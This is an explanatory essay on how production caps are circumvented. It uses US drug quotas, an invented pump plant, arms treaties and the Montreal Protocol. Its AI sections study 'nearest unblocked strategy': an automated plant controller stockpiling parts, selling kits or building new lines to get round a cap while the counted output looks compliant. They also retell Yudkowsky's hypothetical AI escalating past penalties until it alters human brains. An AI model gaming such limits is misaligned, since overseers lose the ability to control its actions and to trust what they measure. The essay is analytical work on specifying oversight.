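# How production caps are circumvented through unfinished goods, split products, new capacity and outside suppliers

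## Production caps and the systems that work under them

A production cap is a hard upper limit on how much a plant or firm may produce in a given period. Governments set most of the familiar ones. Drug quotas keep surplus medicines out of illegal trade, catch limits protect fish stocks, and oil-exporting states agree quotas among themselves to support the price. Arms treaties also aim to hold down a total, but they more often limit the weapons a state holds than the number it builds. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, limited the tonnage of battleships. A cap restricts only what its written definition covers, so a producer that still gains from making more can keep to the limit and expand by stockpiling parts, renaming products, building new lines or paying another firm to make the goods.

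The United States has unusually explicit production caps for drugs. The Controlled Substances Act requires the Attorney General to set a quota for every substance on Schedules I and II, the two most tightly controlled lists, and the Attorney General has delegated this to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) allows the country 150 grams of heroin this year, 12 kilograms of MDMA and nearly 50 tonnes of the sedative gamma-hydroxybutyric acid. Each quota has to cover medical, scientific and industrial needs, lawful exports and reserve stocks, while leaving as little as possible for diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use.

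Caps of this kind also have drawbacks, and the people affected complain. The agency received 5,044 comments on its proposal for 2026, many from patients who could not fill prescriptions for oxycodone or hydrocodone and blamed shrinking quotas. The agency replied that the Food and Drug Administration listed no nationwide shortage of either drug, and that shortages can arise from manufacturing faults and supply disruptions. Whichever side is right, anyone who sets a cap is under pressure to restrict no more than necessary, and a narrowly drawn cap leaves more uncovered.

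Automation is a newer reason to set a production cap. A plant that can order, install or even build its own equipment could in principle keep growing without anyone deciding that it should, and a cap on monthly output looks like a simple way to limit that growth. This scenario is still mostly hypothetical.

### The four parts of a counting rule

The number in a production cap means little without a counting rule, which specifies the unit, the point at which units are counted, the producer covered and the period.

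A cap's unit is what the cap counts or measures. US drug quotas use grams of anhydrous acid or base, the weight of the active substance without water or the other half of a salt. One healthcare company asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to count dosage forms, such as tablets or vials, instead. The agency answered that the statute requires national quotas by substance, though an exception lets it use dosage forms where this would help to avoid overproduction, shortage or diversion. It has done so for individual manufacturers. A national limit in grams does not set how the grams are divided among products. Injectable opioids, some of which were in short supply when the agency wrote, use less than 5% of the relevant quotas.

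A cap's point of counting is the moment a unit is added to the tally. It might be when a batch leaves the reactor, when an item passes its final test, or when a customer takes delivery. Anything at an earlier stage is not counted unless another rule covers it. For some substances, the drug quotas distinguish material "for sale" from material "for conversion", which a manufacturer will turn into a different substance. The second category brings intermediates into the count. An intermediate is a material or part that will become finished product after further steps.

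A production cap may cover a single plant, a firm with all its subsidiaries, or an entire industry. The DEA's national quota limits the combined output of all manufacturers, with individual quotas beneath it, so moving production from one American manufacturer to another does not raise the total allowed. If a cap covers only one named plant, total output can still grow when production moves to another plant.

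The period is how long the tally runs before it resets to zero. The drug quotas run for a calendar year. Under an annual cap with no other conditions, a firm could make one year's full allowance in December and the next year's in January, producing two years' worth in about eight weeks without exceeding either limit.

### What a controller decides

The controller is whoever or whatever decides what a plant makes, buys and builds under the cap. In most firms, several departments share these scheduling, purchasing and investment decisions, but an autonomous system might make them all.

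Scheduling means putting jobs in order, assigning scarce machines, people and materials to them, and fixing when each can start. Grumbach and Görlitz (2026) point out in *APEX* that this is difficult because a machine may stand free while the technician who prepares it is busy elsewhere, and a breakdown or an urgent order can spoil a plan within hours. Purchasing means deciding which materials and parts to order, from whom and in what quantity. Investment concerns new machines, lines and buildings, and takes effect over months or years. A cap on finished goods directly constrains one item in the schedule, but does not restrict purchase orders or building plans.

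AI systems make few of these decisions in ordinary American factories. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responding businesses and found that roughly 18% of firms used AI, with manufacturing behind the knowledge industries. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) used the same survey and put the figure for manufacturers at about 12%. Among firms that used AI, production, sourcing and distribution were the functions least likely to involve it, and these are the functions a controller under a cap would mostly manage. Some 45% of adopters reported using AI in strategy and business development, the category closest to investment. That could mean anything from drafting a market summary to recommending where to build, and 66% of adopters used AI only to assist with existing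 tasks. The survey's response rate was around 10%, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

Industry surveys give a similar picture, though respondents are more optimistic about the future. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* of 2026, 5% of respondents described their factory operations as extensively digitised from end to end. This limits what software can control, since equipment must be able to report to it and take its instructions. Yet 79% agreed that factories will become self-managing, though most agreed only partly. *Agentic AI*, by Henderson, Chavali and Berckman, reports a poll by the same council from early 2025, in which 6% of manufacturers were using agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and 24% expected to within two years. Supply-chain managers are also moving slowly. Of the 140 surveyed by Gartner (2026) in November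 2025, 17% were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes and workflows.

A few plants have reportedly gone much further. The Chinese appliance maker Midea runs 14 AI agents under a central "factory brain" at its washing-machine plant in Jingzhou, according to Yicai's *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification*. The agents' tasks include energy, production, quality control and maintenance. KrASIA's *Midea's "AI agent factory" signals a new model for global manufacturing* cites a reported 90% improvement in scheduling response times. In June 2026 Midea said that 13 agents at its refrigerator plant in Thailand had helped cut order lead times by 43%, and that it had developed another agent to monitor 35 points in its cross-border supply chain. These figures appear to come from the company, and the Jingzhou plant's world-record certificate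 is poor evidence of how much the agents decide without a person's approval.

In the better-documented purchasing cases, a person is in charge. *AI transforms procurement from back office task to strategic front line*, published by Insight on Business, describes how the purchasing director at Kaysun, a Wisconsin maker of injection-moulded components, used AI to find alternative suppliers during a shipping crisis. The search took six hours instead of the two weeks it might once have taken. She decided what to do with the results and called the system "still only a tool".

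Researchers have shown more autonomy in simulation. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) tests language-model agents in a simulated modular factory and reports an average solve rate of 87% for its orchestrator design, in which agents handled both planning and coordination.

 

The paper suggests that, for physical equipment, agents write and test a production program in simulation and an engineer approve it before it runs. Grumbach and Görlitz, who work at a scheduling-software firm, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carry out planners' requests on a small synthetic factory, and all 24 sessions passed independent checks. They also cite an older manufacturing case in which daily updates of the planning system lagged behind events on the floor and employees repeatedly overrode its plans. A single AI controlling scheduling, purchasing and investment is thus an extrapolation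 from systems that mostly advise or act on request, though the arithmetic of a cap is the same whether a person or a program is in control.

### The pump plant

An invented plant makes the arithmetic concrete. It makes water pumps, and its starting point, like that of any assembly business, is a bill of materials: a list of the raw materials, parts and subassemblies that go into one unit of the end product, with the quantity of each. The list has levels. One pump might need a casing, a motor, a seal and a rotor, and the rotor in turn needs a shaft, an impeller and two bearings. To find the requirement for any part, a planner works down the levels:

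number of a part needed = number of parent items × quantity of the part in each parent

An order for 1,000 pumps, each with one rotor and two bearings, requires 1,000 rotors and 2,000 bearings. If a part goes into several products or assemblies, the planner adds up the quantities needed for each. Planning software can also trace a bearing back to the pump order that requires it, and so identify parts that no current order needs. A companion list, the bill of resources, gives the labour and other resources that each product requires.

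The plant's basic figures are these:

| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cap on finished pumps | 1,000 a month |
| Capacity of the component lines | 3,000 sets of parts a month |
| Capacity of the assembly hall | 4,000 pumps a month |
| Labour in one pump | 80 hours |
| Of which, making the parts | 76 hours |
| Of which, final assembly | 4 hours |

A set of parts is everything needed to assemble one pump. Without the cap, and with no stock of parts, the component lines would limit the plant to 3,000 pumps a month. The cap leaves two thirds of the component capacity and three quarters of the assembly capacity unused. Final assembly accounts for only 5% of the labour, so a complete set of parts in storage already contains the other 95%.

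Under the plant's counting rule, the unit is one finished pump, the point of counting is the end of final assembly, the producer covered is this plant alone, and the period is a calendar month. A counter at the exit of the assembly hall registers each pump, and an alarm sounds if the monthly total passes 1,000.

### Silent failure

If the hall finishes 1,400 pumps in March and the controller records 1,000, the controller has falsified the record. An inspector can check the record against a sealed counter, a second counter or the delivery papers. Better measurement helps in this case because the controller has corrupted the measurement.

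Now suppose the hall finishes exactly 1,000 pumps, while the component lines run at full capacity and make 3,000 sets of parts. The hall uses 1,000 sets and the other 2,000 go into a store. The counter correctly reads 1,000, and neither a tamper-proof seal nor an audit of the count would change that. But the stored sets contain 152,000 of the 232,000 hours worked at the plant that month, so about two thirds of its labour has gone into goods that the cap does not count.

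Engineers call it a silent failure when a safeguard stops working without giving any sign of it. The alarm at the pump plant checks only whether finished pumps exceed 1,000 a month, so it stays off however many parts accumulate or new lines go up next door. The overseer sees a steady 1,000 every month, just as they would if the cap were fully effective. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A planning program set to produce as many pumps as possible over several years, but limited to 1,000 a month for now, may fill the store with parts simply because they will be useful if the limit ever rises. How attractive such options are depends on what the controller would gain from a higher cap (the cap's shadow price) and on which uncounted option is closest to the forbidden one (the nearest unblocked strategy).

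Measurements other than counted output can help reveal evasion, but they need interpretation. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on US manufacturing in 2017 and 2021, links industrial AI to more work-in-progress inventory and more investment in robots, and attributes both to the costs of adjusting production. The study did not concern capped plants, but its findings mean that an overseer cannot infer evasion just from finding extra parts and new robots at an AI-run factory.

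The Drug Enforcement Administration uses more data than the counter in the assembly hall provides. When it sets quotas, it considers manufacturers' inventories, sales and past allowances, along with distribution reports and commercial prescription data. Some commenters objected that it lacks real-time figures, and manufacturers and distributors may still report distributions quarterly, although the agency has asked for monthly reports. It uses these data mainly to estimate legitimate need and diversion. At the pump plant, even a quarterly inventory return would show the 2,000 sets that the counter misses.

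## Why a blocked controller turns to the nearest uncounted option

The pump plant's controller fills a store with parts because they are worth something to it and do not count towards the cap. Another uncounted option might be worth more. Constrained optimisation, the mathematics of getting the best result within a limit, gives a way to compare the options and predict which one the controller will use.

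### The cap as an optimisation problem

Let x stand for the controller's whole plan for a month: how many pumps to finish, how many sets of parts to make, what to buy and what to build. Write V(x) for the value of that plan to the controller and c(x) for the number of pumps that the counting rule registers. Under a cap of Q, the controller's problem is:

maximise V(x) subject to c(x) ≤ Q

V depends on the whole plan, while c depends only on finished pumps. Two plans with the same c can therefore differ greatly in V, and the controller will pick the one with the higher V.

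The shadow price of the cap, usually written λ, is what the controller would gain if Q rose by one. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* explain the idea with a firm that has limited raw materials. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit. The cap is like one of these materials because every finished pump uses up one unit of the allowance.

Suppose an extra pump is worth 100 to the controller, after the ordinary cost of making it. Suppose also that the plant could sell at most 3,000 pumps a month, which is also the most its component lines can supply. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 1,001 then adds 100, so λ is 100. It stays at 100 until the cap reaches 3,000, then drops to zero because the plant couldn't make or sell any more.

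Mathematicians often rewrite such a problem by replacing the limit with a charge. The new expression is called the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = V(x) − λ(c(x) − Q)

If a controller had to pay 100 for every counted pump, it would gain nothing by finishing more than 1,000. The cap therefore acts like a hidden tax of 100 on each counted pump, called a shadow price, which uncounted goods avoid. Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that replacing a limit with a price usually works for convex problems (roughly, those in which returns do not grow with scale) but not for every problem. The shadow price can jump when a factory faces an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to build a line. The controller can still make such a choice by comparing the total gain with the total cost.

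Suppose some route yields a pump that the rule does not count, at an extra cost of k. Using it once has the same effect as raising the cap by one, which is worth λ. The net gain is λ − k, so the route is worth using whenever k is below the shadow price λ.

### Closing the options one at a time

The pump plant has four ways round its cap, and their costs are invented:

- It can sell sets of parts as kits for the buyer to assemble. The extra cost of 10 a pump covers packaging and a small discount.
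- It can order pumps from another firm for 30 extra, to cover that firm's margin.
- It can stockpile sets of parts to assemble later. The 40 covers storage, the money tied up and the chance that the cap never rises.
- It can build new capacity on a neighbouring site for 60 a pump, since the rule covers this plant alone.

The table shows what happens as the overseer forbids these options one by one, assuming the controller can use each for all 2,000 pumps it is trying to add.

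| Options the overseer forbids | What the controller does | Extra cost per pump | Gain per pump | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | Sells kits | 10 | 90 | 180,000 |
| Kits | Orders from outside | 30 | 70 | 140,000 |
| Kits, outside orders | Stockpiles sets | 40 | 60 | 120,000 |
| Kits, outside orders, stockpiles | Builds new capacity | 60 | 40 | 80,000 |
| All four | Stays at 1,000 pumps | – | 0 | 0 |

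A patch is a rule that forbids or counts one observed way around the cap. The first three patches here cut the controller's gain by more than half, but the controller still makes, buys or stores 3,000 pumps' worth of product a month. Only the fourth patch reduces that total. An overseer who checked only whether the forbidden activity had stopped would conclude that every patch had worked.

Fines work the same way as bans. A fine of 25 on each kit raises its extra cost to 35, above the 30 for an outside order, so the controller switches from kits to outside orders and production does not fall. To make every option unprofitable, the overseer would need fines above 90 for kits, 70 for outside orders, 60 for stockpiled sets and 40 for new capacity.

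The shadow price is 100 only if the controller has no way round the cap. Once it sells kits, one more unit of allowance only lets it finish a pump it would otherwise have sold in pieces. That saves 10, so the shadow price falls to 10. Successive patches then raise it to 30, 40, 60 and finally 100. A firm that hardly objects to its cap may therefore have found a cheap way round it. Each patch also increases the reward for finding a route that nobody has thought of yet.

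In practice, each option also has a limit. If only 500 customers a month will take kits, the controller sells 500 kits and orders the other 1,500 pumps from outside suppliers, so an overseer may find two or more routes in use at once.

Firms seem to respond to tax rules in a similar way. Love, Heiser and Mortenson (2025), in *Tax Avoidance Through Corporate Accounting*, studied a Texas reform that slightly favoured two business expenses, the cost of goods sold and workers' pay. They found no discernible change in the inputs firms used, but firms reclassified other expenses as cost of goods sold, which shrank the tax base by 4%. This fits the model if, as seems likely, relabelling an expense is cheaper than changing what a business buys.

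A patch can also work because the remaining options cost too much. *Frictions as a Constraint on Tax Planning* (Schizer, 2001) observes that a narrow reform sometimes stops the transaction it targets, while in other cases taxpayers adjust the deal just enough to avoid the new rule. It finds that the outcome often depends on "frictions", which are constraints outside the tax law, such as transaction costs and accounting requirements. In the model, frictions are part of k. If every option except kits cost 120 a pump, a ban on kits would be enough. Such cases may be uncommon, since *Transaction-Specific Tax Reform in Three Steps* (Brennan and Schizer, 2024) describes rules that close single loopholes as often ineffective or even counterproductive.

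### Yudkowsky's account

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), described this pattern in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an AI ranks some action X as best, and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude everything bad about X. The next-best action may be the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty. In the pump plant, the "nearest" option is the one that loses the least value. An option that closely resembles the forbidden one tends to lose little value because it brings most of the same benefit. A kit, for example, already contains 95% of the labour in a pump.

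Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and penalise this, so the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. After they penalise all psychoactive drugs, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. The programmers block these plans too, and for a while all seems well. Eventually the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds that it can alter human brains directly.

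Several of these steps have counterparts at a factory. The new drug resembles a relabelled product, and the separate machine and the paid helpers resemble outside suppliers. The option table gives the controller all four options from the start, while Yudkowsky's AI discovers new ones as its abilities grow. If no workaround appears in the month after a patch, the controller may simply not have found the next option yet.

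The argument depends on three conditions. First, the AI must choose actions by their consequences, or run some other search in which a close substitute can pass the same test as the blocked action. A planning program that compares schedules by profit meets this condition, unlike a machine that repeats a fixed sequence.

The domain must also be rich, meaning that it has too many similar options for the designers to be sure they have described them all. Yudkowsky contrasts this with noughts and crosses. If a program must avoid the centre square, its designers can check the whole board and confirm that no other square serves almost the same purpose. Nobody can check every contract, product design and supplier open to a manufacturer.

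Finally, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value in that domain. Chess is complicated, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess programmer does not have to keep patching the definition of a win. The overseer of the pump plant can state the limit of 1,000 finished pumps exactly, but probably cares about something broader, such as total production or the plant's growth, which the counting rule captures only roughly.

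Yudkowsky concludes that it would be safer to have an AI choose from approved kinds of strategy than to keep adding to a list of forbidden ones.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the discussion under the article. He agreed with most of the reasoning but took it as an argument against one way of building AI. He thought people were unlikely ever to build a system that maximises a goal minus some ad hoc penalties, an approach he said "looks totally doomed". In his view, designers who cannot define what they want need a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. He expected sensible developers to work on better designs, or at least on designs with subtler faults. He also suggested that researchers who dismiss the problem may only mean that advanced AI will not have explicitly represented goals.

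Yudkowsky answered that he had trouble finding a precise point of disagreement. His best guess was that he and Christiano differed over whether advanced agents would be consequentialists, or would maximise anything over a rich range of options. He thought they would, and expected Christiano to offer "approval agents", which choose actions an overseer would approve of, as a counterexample. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that these too would turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the design in more detail. He also promised to make clearer that the article depends on this kind of maximising.

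The exchange did not settle the question for AI in general, but Christiano's objection is weaker for production caps because the goal and the cap often come from different people. A regulator does not design the planning software of the firms it regulates, and a firm that installs profit-maximising software has no reason to build the regulator's wider purpose into it. The resulting system pursues a goal with some exclusions added, even if no one would have chosen that design as a whole. The objection is stronger when a company caps its own plant, because the company can choose a controller with less to gain from extra output.

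### Attributes missing from an objective

Yudkowsky's argument is informal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about objectives that leave something out.

In the model, a person wants more of each of L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state of the world s represents limited resources. C rises with every attribute, so once resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

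Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose one of those attributes were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the objective. That would improve its score, so the state could not have been final.

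The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimises only the first two. Overall value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose.

A second theorem describes when the damage has no limit. Roughly, any change taken far enough must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any standard one might set. At least one unmentioned attribute must also have a low enough minimum.

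The first theorem, which concerns neglected goods, applies to a cap if we treat the absence of uncounted production, which the overseer wants, as the neglected good. This good reaches its floor when the plant makes as much uncounted product as it can. The controller's objective includes only profit, and each kit or outside order increases profit at the expense of this good. The theorem then predicts that uncounted production will rise to its maximum, which at the pump plant is 2,000 pumps' worth a month.

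This prediction holds only while more uncounted production brings more profit. At the pump plant, it stops holding at 3,000 pumps a month, because there are no buyers for more, and it would not hold at all if every way around the cap cost more than 100 a pump.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the second theorem is also less general than it appears. In his example, true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and resources limit them so that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximises only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If both started at 3, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can fall no further than zero. Neth also points out that the theorem excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and that it describes only the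 long run.

These criticisms matter for factories. A single plant's machinery limits how much it can produce uncounted, so the theorem about unlimited damage describes it poorly. The theorem fits better if the controller can keep building factories, since each one increases the maximum possible damage.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which suits production caps better. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and that any possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimisation then ends in a worse state than it started from, though the damage may be limited. Someone who imposes a cap probably believes something like this: uncounted production is below its maximum now, and no extra profit would make up for letting it reach that maximum.

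Mentioning every attribute does not fully solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that include everything people care about but with the wrong relative weights. In one example, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The same could happen at the pump plant if its counting rule treated a kit as half a pump. With the other routes closed, the controller would earn most by making no finished pumps and selling 2,000 kits, enough for twice as many pumps as the cap was meant to allow. Cross and colleagues prove that badly weighted objectives with very bad outcomes can exist, but note that they have not shown how likely such objectives are.

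In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can do something roughly like patching by replacing the robot's objective at regular intervals. In the worst case, the robot destroys a great deal of an attribute the objective omits for a tiny gain, and the person's best move is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes, the person can secure steady improvement for a time by always choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and people use simplified objectives because they cannot do that. Patching a cap has the same difficulty, because an overseer who could list and rank every uncounted option could have written a complete counting rule in the first place.

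### When the pattern should not appear

In the model, a controller has no reason to look for a way round a cap that does not bind. If customers want only 800 pumps a month, the cap's shadow price is zero, and selling a kit at an extra cost of 10 would be a pure loss. This follows from the general rule that Boyd and Vandenberghe call complementary slackness, under which a limit that the best plan does not reach has a multiplier of zero. A controller that plans ahead may still find it worth storing sets of parts in May if it expects orders for 1,400 pumps every month from June.

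The shadow price is also zero when the controller gains nothing from more output. For example, a scheduling program might have to fill a fixed order for 1,000 pumps as cheaply and punctually as possible. Even if the plant ran exactly at its cap, raising the cap would not help the program fill the order. The program might still keep spare parts for breakdowns, but keeping many more than breakdowns could use up would not help either.

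Patching can also succeed if the options are few enough to list. If a sealed plant makes one product from a material that only the overseer supplies, and its controller cannot buy, sell or build, the overseer could check each remaining option and close it. Limiting the decisions a controller makes brings an ordinary factory closer to this position. At the pump plant, a controller that only schedules work could not sell kits, order from outside or build new capacity, but it could still run the component lines and stockpile sets. The overseer would then need only one patch, on stockpiles, instead of four.

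The more theoretical *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect objective, unless its designers specify that objective in astronomical detail. The paper also finds that an agent with tightly constrained capabilities can still improve on present performance. This second result concerns an abstract model and does not establish how tight the limits on a factory's controller would need to be.

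## Choosing what to count

An overseer who cannot take decisions away from a controller can still change what the cap counts. At the pump plant, kits and stored parts fall outside the cap because it counts only finished pumps. If it limited kilograms, working hours or bearings instead, those parts would add to the total, and the controller would look for options that used little of whatever the new cap counted.

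### The possible units

| Counted unit | What it measures well | What it leaves out | What a controller would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished items | Goods ready for use | Parts, kits, and the size or quality of each item | Store parts, sell kits, make bigger pumps |
| Mass | Total material in the goods | Performance per kilogram | Make lighter, more powerful pumps |
| Value | Unlike products on one scale | Changes in quantity when prices fall | Sell pumps cheaply and charge more for servicing |
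| A key input | Everything that contains the input, finished or not | Goods made with less of it or none | Redesign the pump, or buy the input before the cap starts |
| Work embodied in goods | Parts and finished goods on one scale | Productivity gains and suppliers' work | Automate, or buy in parts that take a lot of labour |
| Machine hours | Activity at every stage in the plant | Output per hour and work done elsewhere | Install faster machines, send machining out |
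| Installed capacity | What the plant could make at short notice | How hard the plant runs, and capacity elsewhere | Add shifts, speed up existing lines |

Counting embodied work removes the advantage of stockpiling parts. Suppose the overseer replaces the limit of 1,000 pumps a month with one of 80,000 hours of labour, which is what 1,000 pumps need. If the controller makes only parts in the first month, it gets 1,052 sets. Assembling them in the second month takes about 4,200 hours, which leaves enough for 947 complete pumps. The two months yield 1,999 pumps, compared with 2,000 under steady production.

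A cap on labour hours allows more pumps as the labour needed for each one falls. If new equipment halves the labour per pump to 40 hours, the same cap allows 2,000 pumps. Full automation could cut the labour close to zero, and the cap would then limit almost nothing. A cap on machine hours has a similar problem, since a faster machine makes more in each hour.

The overseer could instead write a schedule of standard hours, under which a set of parts always counts as 76 hours, no matter how quickly the plant makes it. Someone must then keep the schedule up to date, because the controller has a reason to introduce parts it does not list. A bought-in motor counts as zero unless the schedule includes the supplier's work.

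A key input can be simpler to check. Each pump has two bearings, so a limit of 2,000 bearings a month would cover pumps, kits and stored rotors alike. The limit would stop working as intended if an engineer designed a rotor that ran on one bearing.

### What makes a good unit

People usually cap a product because too much of it would do some kind of harm. Suppose that each item of product i adds wᵢ to the count and hᵢ to the harm. If the cap is Q and both quantities simply add up, then:

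greatest possible harm = Q × the largest value of hᵢ / wᵢ

The ratio is the harm per counted unit. If it is the same for every product, the controller can switch between products without increasing the harm. If one product's ratio is ten times higher than the rest, the cap allows up to ten times the harm that its author may have had in mind. The cap does not limit a harmful product that adds nothing to the count, although the plant's capacity still does.

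Suppose the overseer caps pumps to protect an underground water supply. A standard pump moves 10 cubic metres an hour and a large one moves 40. A cap of 1,000 pumps therefore allows either 10,000 or 40,000 cubic metres an hour, depending on which size the controller makes. Capping total pumping capacity, in cubic metres an hour, would remove this difference. A good unit measures something close to the harm. The amount of water actually pumped would be closer than capacity, but the factory cannot measure it.

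A good unit is also hard to substitute. Fuel for a reactor or a bomb needs fissile material, which no cheaper ingredient can replace, whereas a bearing has many possible substitutes. Even a scarce input is a poor unit if the controller can get the same benefit from a product that does not contain it.

The overseer must be able to observe the unit being counted without relying on the controller's word. Finished pumps are easy to check because they pass through one door, but embodied work is hard to check because measuring it depends on records from every workstation.

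A unit is also more useful if it can be added up across stages. With labour hours, 76 for the parts and 4 for assembly make 80. Item counts can't be added this way, because a casing and a motor are not two pumps. Sales values count the same work twice if the overseer adds the price of a rotor to the price of the pump that contains it. The weight of the active substance, which American drug quotas use, avoids some of these problems.

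Finally, the unit should keep its meaning when engineers redesign the product. The naval treaties between the world wars limited tonnage and gun calibre, which gave shipbuilders strong reasons to design around those limits. Whoever controls a pump plant would have similar reasons to redesign a rotor.

These criteria often conflict because the units closest to the harm tend to be harder to observe. This conflict shaped the history of nuclear arms control.

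### Missile launchers and warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of SALT I. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. Each side could check the other's launchers by satellite, but counting the warheads inside the missiles would have required inspections that neither government was ready to accept.

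The agreement held the United States to 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union to about 1,618. It allowed the United States up to 710 submarine launch tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each side had to retire older launchers to reach those ceilings. It did not limit warheads or bombers.

By then, engineers could fit one missile with several warheads that separated in flight and struck different targets. During the 1970s the United States deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with up to three warheads each, and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. This raised the number of separate targets that the 1,046 launchers could strike from 1,046 to about 6,600, without adding any launchers. The Soviet Union eventually put missiles with up to ten warheads each into its 308 largest silos.

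The United States was already adding warheads to its missiles when it deployed the first Minuteman IIIs in 1970, two years before the freeze. But once the agreement limited launchers and not warheads, adding warheads was an obvious way to enlarge a missile force. In the formula, the harm per counted launcher rose roughly threefold for one type of missile and tenfold for others.

New START, which took effect in 2011, used a unit closer to the harm, the warhead. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers. For missiles, it counted the warheads actually on board. Each country could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year to check the other's declarations.

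Bombers were an exception. Each counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, so a count of loaded weapons would usually have been zero, and the negotiators agreed on one per aircraft. Sixty bombers therefore added 60 to the total, even though they would carry 600 weapons in a war if each were loaded with ten. Warheads in storage did not count either, so each side could keep a reserve to load onto its missiles later.

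In September 2022 the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia declared 1,549, one below the New START limit. These counts had become harder to check because inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, which ended the binding limits on both countries' strategic forces.

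### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty of 1987, limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. A tonne of one chemical can do much more damage than a tonne of another, so negotiators gave each an ozone-depleting potential, a weight that compares its effect with that of the refrigerant CFC-11. UNEP's *Article 3*, from the treaty text that the United Nations Environment Programme publishes, tells each country to multiply its annual production of each substance by this weight and add up the results within each group:

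calculated production of a group = Σ Pᵢ × ODPᵢ

Here Pᵢ is production of substance i in tonnes and ODPᵢ is its weight. The treaty's definition of production, as UNEP gives it in the amended text, is:

Pᵢ = amount made − amount destroyed by approved methods − amount entirely used as feedstock

A feedstock is a chemical that a manufacturer turns into a different chemical. The treaty's original wording, in UNEP's *Article 1*, subtracted only the amount destroyed.

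*The Montreal Protocol* (2019), an edition of the treaty's annexes, lists weights of 1.0 for CFC-11, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for the fire-extinguishing gas halon-1301. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 would have a calculated level of 140 tonnes. If it used all the CFC-113 as feedstock, the level would be 100 tonnes. Ten tonnes of halon-1301 would also count as 100 tonnes, but halon-1301 is in a separate group, so a country could not make more of it by giving up CFCs.

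Weighting makes substitution less of a problem, at least for the harm that the weights measure. CFC-11 and CFC-12 both have an ozone weight of 1.0, so a producer could replace CFC-11 with CFC-12 without changing the count. But the same annexes list their warming effects over a century as 4,750 and 10,900 times that of carbon dioxide, so the switch would more than double the warming.

#### Why feedstock was left out

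Manufacturers use up feedstock in a chemical reaction, so only what leaks can reach the ozone layer. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exclusion of feedstock from the production caps to two assumptions from the 1990s. The treaty's technical advisers estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of the feedstock produced. They also expected emissions to fall, because carbon tetrachloride was then a major feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be phased out, and few people expected other uses to matter much.

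Both assumptions were wrong. Reimann and colleagues report that feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They estimate that typical losses are 3.6% of production, with 2.5% lost during manufacture, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% when a plant converts the feedstock into its final product. For carbon tetrachloride, the total is 4.3%.

Air measurements were important in exposing the problem. After the 2010 phase-out of carbon tetrachloride for uses that release it, tens of thousands of tonnes still entered the atmosphere each year. A 0.5% leak from feedstock, plus emissions from landfills and PVC plastic production, could not account for that much.

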